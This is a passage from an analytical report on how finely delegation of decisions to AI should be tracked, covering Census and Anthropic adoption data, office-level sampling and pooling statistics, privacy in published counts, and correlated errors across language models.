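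AI use varies widely by sector, state and firm size. In the spring, the share of firms using AI was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). State shares range from 10.8 percent in West Virginia to 23.2 percent in Colorado, according to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics. Averages over six surveys up to early October, calculated in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), range from 21.1 percent for firms with five to nine employees to 40.7 percent for those with 250 or more. Firms with one to four employees are slightly ahead of those with five to nineteen.

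Large firms use AI more, so the measured rate of use depends on whether one counts firms or workers, just as the measured spread of dial telephones depended on whether one counted cities or people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms had 32 percent of all employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used it.

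The poster version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels at which the survey's results are available. The most detailed results by industry are for subsectors and combinations of sector and firm size, and the most detailed by place are for states and the 25 largest metropolitan areas. Some cells are missing even at these levels. Poleg warns in *Business AI use by state* that suppressed cells and sampling variation limit comparisons between states.

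Figures for smaller groups are also noisier. In health care and social assistance, the share of businesses using AI went from 21.6 percent in late January to 18.6 percent two weeks later and 21.8 percent two weeks after that. The dip probably reflects a change in which businesses were surveyed rather than a change in AI use, because each business answers only once every 12 weeks.

The survey's biggest jump came from a change in its wording. Until November 2025 its question covered AI use in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. The question then covered AI use in any business function, and the share rose to about 17 percent. For firms with at least 250 employees, Willison reports about 12 percent in September 2025 and 30 percent in February 2026. In October 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"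 in the question. In the next survey, the share fell 0.4 points nationally and 3 points in health care, which may be noise, a reaction to the new term, or both.

Other surveys produce very different headline figures because they count different things:

| Who or what counts | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, Census survey, end of 2025 | 18% |
| US individuals, generative AI for work, November 2025 | 41% |
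| US businesses that paid for AI, in one payment company's records, September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | 69% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the first two figures. The third comes from the payment company Ramp and appears in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), and the fourth is from Yotzov and colleagues. None of them is wrong, but a chart that switched from one to another would show a sudden surge in AI use that never happened.

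Two projects measure AI use in more detail than by state or sector alone. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* measures how many workers in a given industry and state say they use AI frequently. It pools a year of responses, which makes it useful for comparing these groups but not for dating a change within one. Microsoft's *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (2026) estimates the share of people who use AI in every US county. County samples are small, so its statistical model also uses data from neighbouring counties. This reduces noise but probably also reduces real differences between counties. If use doubled in one small county and stayed level in those around it, the model would tend to underestimate the increase. The county estimates may therefore be poorly suited to detecting an abrupt local change.

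Firms' answers to a yes-or-no question about AI use also change too early to capture later, larger shifts. A firm counts as a user from the first time an employee drafts an advertisement with AI, and its answer stays the same if it later lets AI systems choose its suppliers and set its prices. If 250 out of 1,000 firms use AI and 50 of those hand over all their purchasing decisions to AI in the same month, the share of firms using AI stays at 25 percent.

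The Census Bureau asked more detailed questions in a supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent used it only to assist employees with their tasks. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that 10 percent of the firms using AI said it now performed tasks that employees used to do. Bonney and colleagues found that 71 percent of the firms that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Together, these figures imply that about 1.8 percent of all firms had shifted any tasks from employees to AI, and about 0.5 percent had shifted more than a few.

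The supplement also asked how AI had affected total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent said it had not changed. Garcia Luna specifies that these are shares of the firms that use AI. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.8, 2.6 and 94.6 percent. At least in this survey, the effects firms reported hardly changed as AI use spread. But firms may not count vacancies they never advertised, and the payroll data suggest that this is where young workers are losing out.

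### Whole tasks handed over

The most detailed data on how people divide work with AI come from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Its Economic Index classifies samples of real sessions, counting a session as automated if the user gives Claude a task, such as "Translate this document", with little or no further input, or only passes back corrections.

The mid-2026 edition separately rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translation rates near the bottom because the original text largely determines the result, so people can hand over a whole task of this kind and still leave Claude little to decide. Building a website, designing a game or preparing a presentation rates much higher because each involves many choices the user has not specified.

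Claude's autonomy was on average 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a product built mainly for programming, than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. Anthropic attributes about a third of this difference to a different mix of outputs, and the other two thirds, or about 0.25 points, to people delegating more when they do the same kind of task. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, including scripts and code snippets, where it was 0.53 points higher. Part of the difference remains when the products use the same family of models.

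The difference between products is clearest for blog posts and articles. The median session that produced one involved 13 rounds of exchange between the user and Claude in chat and Cowork, but only one human instruction in Claude Code. If an office moved all its writing from chat and Cowork to Claude Code, its employees might go from 13 interventions per article to one within a week. This is the closest any of these sources comes to showing a sharp local change, but it compares different sessions, not the same people before and after a switch. People who write articles in Claude Code may have wanted less involvement from the start.

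The index now samples continuously and allows hourly comparisons, so it can reveal abrupt changes in how people use Claude. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply. A shared deadline caused this spike, which subsided once the deadline passed, so it was a jump in the driver and not a regime shift.

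Anthropic's public dashboard reports Claude use for every US state and hundreds of occupations. The occupation describes the task in the session, not necessarily the user's job, so someone who asks Claude to check a contract appears under legal work whether or not they are a lawyer. In a linked survey of about 9,700 users, managers made up 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. The task categories therefore don't correspond to groups of workers, let alone offices. The dashboard also excludes work done with other companies' AI systems.

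Users who delegate more are more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, and they report learning from AI about as often as other users. Anthropic points out that people can lose skills without noticing, so these reports do not rule out the kind of dependence that Huang and Vishnoi model. Tests of how well people work without AI would be better evidence than their own impressions.

The main series compare as follows:

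| Source | Quantity | Headline | Spread beneath it | Finest published level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Jobs, by exposure to AI | Employment up 6% | −11% to +10% among ages 22–25 | One occupation and age group, monthly |
| U.S. Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 24.6% in October 2026 | About 14% in retail, 39.7% in information (spring 2026) | Subsector, sector by firm size, state or large metropolitan area |
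| Anthropic | Claude's autonomy, from 1 to 5 | 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork | 0.53 points higher for scripts, not higher for 5 of 31 types of output | One type of output in one product |

### Who makes the decisions

No row in this table describes a single firm or office, and none measures authority. Authority depends on what happens to the output afterwards, which neither session records nor payroll records contain. For example, a user may throw away a plan from a highly autonomous session, while a calculation with almost no autonomy may automatically determine who gets a loan.

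At the level of a single firm, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) worked six hours for every hour that the company's employees worked. This counts only agents that employees interact with. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many now build tools to keep track of the agents instead.

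These figures describe a unit in which people can no longer practically review all the output. They do not show that people have lost control, because someone who reads a tenth of the output may still choose the goals, check the important results and stop an agent that goes wrong. The agents' share of hours grew quickly, but this does not establish an abrupt handover, because hours of work do not show when, or whether, a particular decision passed from a person to a system. Anthropic is also one of the least typical firms in the economy, and the Census survey would count it as one AI user among many.

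Public registers of the algorithms that government agencies use could provide records for individual offices. But an entry that only names a system is no more useful for detecting a handover than a "yes" in a business survey. The entry would also need to give the date the system began deciding cases, the share of cases it decides, and the share of its decisions that officials overturn.

None of these sources shows an office, firm or agency abruptly handing its decisions to AI. That is only weak evidence that such handovers are rare, because a branch that changed its loan rule overnight would not show up in any of the national series. The change would show up in the share of loans decided without a person's approval and in the number of employees who could still assess an application on their own.

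## How finely would delegation to AI have to be tracked?

There is no accepted standard for how finely to track delegation to AI. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that even financial authorities use different definitions of AI. Fewer than half of the authorities it asked collected data every year, and none collected it more often.

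Any answer must therefore be inferred from the effects of averaging in other fields. Evidence from those fields suggests tracking each office or organisation that can independently hand decisions to AI, often enough to date the handover. This is much finer than a breakdown by sector and state. It need not cost more, because finding large local changes doesn't require precise estimates.

### Which unit to track

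Data can reveal a tipping point only if they are collected at the scale where the feedback behind it operates, or a finer one. For delegation, the natural unit is the smallest body that can decide on a handover to AI and within which that handover reinforces itself.

Suppose a country's benefits agency has 100 local offices, each with 40 caseworkers who together decide 10,000 disability claims a year. One office lets an AI system decide the simple claims. The office does not replace caseworkers who leave, and new recruits no longer learn the job on simple claims. A year later, when the manager has to choose who will handle moderately difficult claims, the office has fewer people who could do it, so the AI system looks like the obvious choice. The loss of staff and skills has made the next handover more likely and a return to human decisions harder.

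| Candidate unit | Who can decide on a handover? | Does the handover reinforce itself there? |
|---|---|---|
| One task, such as checking an income statement | The office | Barely, because caseworkers keep most of their skills |
| A team of eight | Rarely the team itself | Partly, but the team can borrow staff from the next one |
| An office | Its manager, if offices set their own procedures | Yes, through lost staff, practice and training |
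| The whole agency | Headquarters, if it sets one rule for all offices | Yes, also through training courses that close |
| All public benefits | Several agencies, each for itself | Weakly, through a shared labour market |
| The country | Parliament, in rare cases | Slowly, through education and politics |

Delegation has to be tracked office by office if managers set their own procedures. If headquarters sets one rule for everyone, all 100 offices switch on the same day and the national figure for disability claims would show the jump clearly, so the agency can be tracked as a single unit. Local data matter most where many separate bodies can hand decisions to AI. Likewise, a company with one purchasing department is a single unit, while a franchise whose branches buy for themselves has as many units as branches.

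An office can also hand over one kind of decision to AI and keep another. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that firms should assess their dependence on AI service by service, because a service may have no way to continue without its AI system, even if that system is accurate and well documented. A useful record would therefore cover one kind of decision in one office, such as disability claims in a particular town's office.

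The interval between observations matters too. If the share of an office's work delegated to AI jumps from 20 to 90 percent at the end of June, its averages for the year before, that year and the year after are 20, 55 and 90 percent. Those averages look like a steady climb over two years, while monthly figures would show the jump.

### What detail costs

Each office in the example makes 1 percent of the country's decisions on disability claims. If one office goes from 20 to 90 percent delegated, the national figure rises by only 0.7 percentage points. If that rise were from 20 to 20.7 percent, a survey would need about 25,000 responses before the change and another 25,000 after it to distinguish the rise from chance. Even then, the survey would not show whether one office had changed a lot or all of them had changed slightly.

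A breakdown into cells helps to locate a change, but every cell needs its own sample. The number of responses needed to estimate a share p within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a share of 20 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives about 246 responses. Twenty sectors in 50 states make 1,000 cells, so a single round takes about 246,000 responses. Monthly rounds would take nearly 3 million a year.

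Such a survey would still miss the office's handover. Suppose each state has two benefit offices, and disability claims are a tenth of its public sector's decisions. One office then accounts for 5 percent of its cell, and its handover moves the cell's figure by 3.5 points, which is less than the margin of error.

The responses must also come from many different offices. If each office delegates either all its decisions or none, a second response from the same office adds no information, so 246 responses from ten offices are no more informative than one response from each. Ordinary formulas for sampling error treat responses as independent, so they are most misleading when local shifts are sharpest.

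Finer tracking also produces more false alarms. If an analyst tests 1,000 cells for change at the 5 percent level, about 50 will trigger an alarm even if nothing has changed. If ten cells have really changed and the test catches eight of them, the analyst will have about 58 alarms and won't know which eight are real. Monthly tests would produce about 600 false alarms a year.

Testing at the stricter 0.005 percent level solves most of this problem by reducing the expected number of false alarms per round from 50 to 0.05. But a cell with 246 responses in each round then has to change by about 15 points, instead of 7, to trigger an alarm. That would be a serious loss for someone interested in small changes, but a handover of 70 points would easily trigger an alarm under either test.

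Looking only for large changes also requires far fewer samples. Suppose an inspector draws 20 recent claims at random from each office and investigates if the system decided at least 12 of them. An office where the system decides 20 percent of claims would trigger an investigation about once in 10,000 checks, while an office at 90 percent would almost always trigger one. Checking all 100 offices takes 2,000 claims, less than 1 percent of what the survey of sectors and states requires. However, the inspector needs a list of offices and access to their files, which are often harder to get than survey responses.

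### Sentinels, pooling and logs

Following a few units closely over time takes less effort than tracking all of them. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that such longitudinal studies might detect a loss of human control over military systems, once researchers have defined that loss more clearly. These studies can show how quickly handovers happen, what comes before them and whether they last, but they are much worse at detecting handovers elsewhere. If 2 percent of offices hand over their decisions each year, a sample of 50 offices will average one handover a year but have none in about one year in three.

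The choice of which sites to monitor also matters. Monitoring along the Swedish coast largely missed the spread of stickleback because it concentrated on bays that the change had not yet reached. A sample of benefit offices should therefore include those under the most pressure to automate, such as offices with long backlogs and many vacancies.

Tracking should also cover new units. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows a fixed set of 25,000 firms that stayed in the payroll data for all five years studied. This keeps turnover among firms from being mistaken for change within them, but it also leaves out any company founded during those years, even one that delegates more to AI than any older firm.

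Statistical pooling makes small samples more useful by combining each cell's own result with the average of all cells:

estimate = w × (cell's own share) + (1 − w) × (average share)

w = v / (v + p(1 − p)/n)

Here v is the variance of the true shares across cells, p is the average share and n is the number of responses in the cell. When a cell has few responses, the weight w is small, so the estimate stays close to the average.

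Pooling works well for ordinary cells but can badly understate a jump in delegation, which is what matters here. Suppose the average share is 20 percent and the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a cell's measured share is 90 percent, the pooled estimate is 86 percent with 246 responses, 59 percent with 20 and only 37 percent with five. When there are few responses, the method treats much of the jump as noise because it assumes that cells differ only moderately. A model that allows for two groups of cells, one with little delegation and one with a lot, would shrink a real jump much less. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates would let readers check how much pooling changed each cell's share.

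Administrative logs require no sampling. A benefits agency already records every decision and could add the name and version of the system involved, whether a caseworker opened the file before the decision, and whether anyone changed the result. The Financial Stability Board includes the degree of automated decision-making among its suggested indicators.

Even complete records depend on how terms are defined. The Board notes that firms differ on whether to call a model they bought from outside and then modified a third-party model or their own. "Human approval" is also ambiguous. Shelby cites a 2024 survey of British financial firms in which most uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but firms described only a few as fully autonomous. A caseworker who approves 300 proposals an hour without opening the files would count as a human decision-maker unless the log also recorded the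 time spent on each case.

### Privacy and the boundaries of cells

Detailed data can expose individuals. In an office with three caseworkers, figures on how often each overrules the system may reveal who is slow or stubborn, and a rare kind of claim may identify the person who made it. Statistical agencies usually withhold figures for very small groups, but this would hide the small offices that can lose the ability to work without AI when two people leave.

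Publishing a count of offices instead of describing each one avoids much of the risk of identifying them. "Fourteen of 100 offices delegate more than 80 percent of their decisions" identifies no one. The agency can also add a random error of one or two offices to the count, so that nobody can work out a single office's status by comparing two publications. That error hardly matters for a count of 14 but would make a count of two useless. Regulators could see the detailed records under confidentiality rules while the public sees only the counts.

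The way analysts draw cells also affects what they find. Suppose ten of the 100 offices delegate everything and the other 90 delegate 10 percent, for a national average of 19 percent. If the ten offices make up one of ten equal regions, that region is at 100 percent and the other nine are at 10 percent. If the same ten offices are spread out, one to a region, every region is at 19 percent, and analysts can't tell from the regional figures that some offices delegate everything.

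Card and colleagues faced this problem with census tracts that did not match the neighbourhoods people had in mind. The best protection for delegation data is to store them by office, so that others can regroup them by region, size, supplier or type of claim. Analysts should also choose their groupings before looking at the results, because with enough ways to divide 100 offices, some grouping will show a striking jump by chance.

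### What to publish besides the mean

Suppose offices in each of two countries delegate an average of 40 percent of their decisions to AI. In one country, every office delegates 40 percent. In the other, 60 offices delegate 10 percent and the remaining 40 delegate 85 percent.

| Statistic | Every office at 40% | Offices at 10% or 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean share delegated | 40% | 40% |
| Offices above 80% | 0 | 40 |
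| Offices between 20% and 80% | 100 | 0 |
| Standard deviation between offices | 0 points | 37 points |

The share of offices above a few set levels of delegation, such as 50, 80 and 95 percent, is enough to tell these countries apart. A chart of the whole distribution is better, because two peaks with few offices between them suggest that offices cross the middle quickly. Two peaks do not prove a tipping point, since two groups of offices might follow different rules. Agencies should also publish the figures both with each office counted equally and with offices weighted by number of claims, so that readers can see when one large office dominates.

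If each office's record shows when it first passed 80 percent and stayed there for three months, analysts can see how long handovers take and whether many happen around the same time, which a single snapshot can't show. The three-month condition prevents an office that fluctuates around 80 percent from being counted as crossing again every few weeks. Analysts should separately count offices that fall back below 80 percent, because a rising net total can hide them.

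Data on whether people could still take the work back are the hardest to collect. They may also be the most important, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

Shelby proposes counting a human fallback only if it has staff who are still competent to work without the AI system and who practise often enough. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", even if the firm's register lists it.

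Staffing is easy to measure. If the example office shrinks from 40 caseworkers to eight, and each can decide 250 claims a year, the share of its 10,000 annual claims that it could handle without the system drops from 100 to 20 percent. To measure competence, the office could have caseworkers decide 100 random claims each quarter without seeing the system's proposals. Comparing their decisions with those proposals would also help show whether the system is slowly getting worse, which a monitor that checks only for outages would miss because the system still answers on time.

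Accidental outages also provide evidence of reliance on AI. The Financial Stability Board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings, which suggests that some traders had come to rely on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates individual users' dependence on AI from their conversations with Claude, on a scale from functioning normally without AI to struggling when it is unavailable. These ratings are based on what people write while using the system, so a real interruption would be a stronger test.

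### When offices share a supplier

The case for fine tracking depends on offices having different thresholds and shifting at different times. That may not hold if offices share suppliers, which could lead them to hand decisions to AI at the same time. Shared suppliers could also cause offices that have already delegated decisions to fail at the same time.

A new model reaches every customer at about the same time. With the spread of thresholds in the earlier examples, a release that raises the driver from 45 to 55 pushes 38 percent of offices past their thresholds at once. Lenton and colleagues call this pattern in ecosystems clustered tipping, and distinguish it from propagating tipping, in which one local shift causes the next. But in practice, procurement rules, budgets and training would spread the handovers over months or years, as they did with telephone exchanges.

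Offices may share a driver, such as a new release, but they may also be coupled. For instance, the supplier might use its income from early customers to improve the system, or the agency might close its training course once half the offices stop sending recruits. The dates of crossing also help distinguish a shared driver from coupling. Handovers that bunch after each release point to the shared driver, while handovers that keep spreading between releases are more consistent with coupling.

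Once many offices use similar systems, their mistakes may coincide. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that the scattered mistakes of many people could give way to the shared mistakes of a few similar models. Even a weak correlation between offices' errors makes their average error much less stable. If the errors of any two of 100 offices have a correlation r, the average error fluctuates as much as it would across 100/(1 + 99r) independent offices, which is about nine when r is 0.1 and about two when r is 0.5.

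The damage can grow faster than the number of mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models farms that follow AI advice, where the environmental cost rises with the square of the total excess or shortfall in fertilizer. If each of 100 farms is typically off by one unit and their errors are independent, the total is typically off by about 10 units. If they all make the same one-unit error, the total is off by 100 units and the cost is 100 times as high.

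Several recent studies find that models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

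Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Part of this gap is harmless, because any competent assessors would agree about the weakest applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm for all decisions raises the risk of the same people being rejected everywhere.

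Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 reflects events that were hard to predict rather than flaws the models share, because the study measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Two forecasters who always answered 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

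The results also depend on the task. In Spiro's forecasts, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 62 tasks of a different kind and found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, although a group of weaker models reached 0.90. An agency therefore can't rely on a general estimate of how similar two models are.

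The choice of baseline matters even more. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that independent models will agree more than their accuracy predicts if some questions are easy and others hard. When they took difficulty into account, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, shared mistakes made questions look hard, and the correlation vanished. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the models are independent or that they all tend to make the same mistakes.

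Tieman and Markou (2026) found in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that buying from several companies gives limited protection against shared failures. They measured how differently 38 models write by checking how much better their answers compress together than separately. Shared failure on ten other tests averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 among the most different, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Choosing models that behave differently might reduce shared failures by about half, but would not eliminate them.

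Dependence on suppliers should be measured separately, by counting underlying models instead of vendors. Suppose eight vendors each serve an eighth of the offices, but six of them build on the same model and the other two each use a different one. One model then has 75 percent of the market and two have 12.5 percent each, which is as concentrated as a market with about 1.7 equal suppliers. The Financial Stability Board suggests counting how many institutions use each of the main pre-trained models. No single office can do this, since it knows only its own contracts.

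A second measure should test directly for shared errors. The agency could give every system the same few hundred past claims with known correct outcomes and count how often the systems make the same wrong decision. Caseworkers could also decide these claims and rate how hard each one is, which would provide the independent baseline that Jo and colleagues lacked.

AI systems that behave alike at first may not stay alike if their surroundings respond to what they do. In the simulated freight markets of *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents made extremely similar choices on the first day. Whether their choices stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to those choices. Benefit decisions have no prices to correct a shared error. Appeals are the nearest equivalent, but they work only if a person or a different kind of system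 decides them.

### Objections to tracking in such detail

Delegation may have no thresholds. Every office might hand over a little more each year, in which case the mean would describe the process well and a detailed survey would waste money. Current evidence does not rule this out, which is a good reason to begin with a small panel. If 50 offices went from little delegation to a lot and none did so abruptly, the true share of abrupt handovers would probably be below 6 percent, and the agency could skip the detailed survey. The panel would also have to include offices that lost access to their AI system, because a gradual handover can still be hard to reverse.

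Another objection is that national figures are enough if the harm is national, which is true for some harms. If the concern is that governments will depend less on taxes from workers, the relevant number is labour's share of national income. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 national indicators of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Local data would add little to these national measures.

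The objection is partly right even for benefit offices. If ten offices can no longer decide claims without AI, the other 90 can lend them caseworkers, so the agency's total capacity is what matters. But lending works only if the offices do not all need help at once. If they share a supplier, an outage hits all of them on the same day. The total also leaves out whether caseworkers from one region know the local hospitals and employers in another. An agency would need to track both its total capacity without AI and the number of offices that could not get through a week on their own.

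*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment lack social mechanisms. According to the paper, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that reinforces the loss of human influence but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, political movements and new laws. The paper predicts that countries will move at different speeds and that some trends will reverse. It also predicts sudden breaks, which could come before any technical breakthrough if enough people act on the belief that one is near.

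The critique weakens the case for monitoring a steady slide toward a known end point, but it strengthens the case for local data, because an average hides reversals and differences in speed. It also suggests recording events such as appeals, union agreements that limit AI, and decisions to take work back. The paper supports its expectations mainly with historical analogies, such as the machine-breaking of the Luddites, which it treats as guides to thinking rather than forecasts. It therefore does not show that resistance will be strong enough to stop a local handover, and in a small office the caseworkers most likely to object may already have left.

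The same paper stresses that descriptions can change what they describe, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a bank. Tracking delegation can have this effect too. If an agency publishes that 60 percent of offices have handed over their disability claims to AI, the remaining managers may conclude that they are falling behind. Each office would then be responding to the total, the kind of influence most likely to turn a gradual trend into a jump. If the agency also published how many offices have taken work back and how well each group's decisions hold up on appeal, those managers would have more than the adoption rate to guide them.
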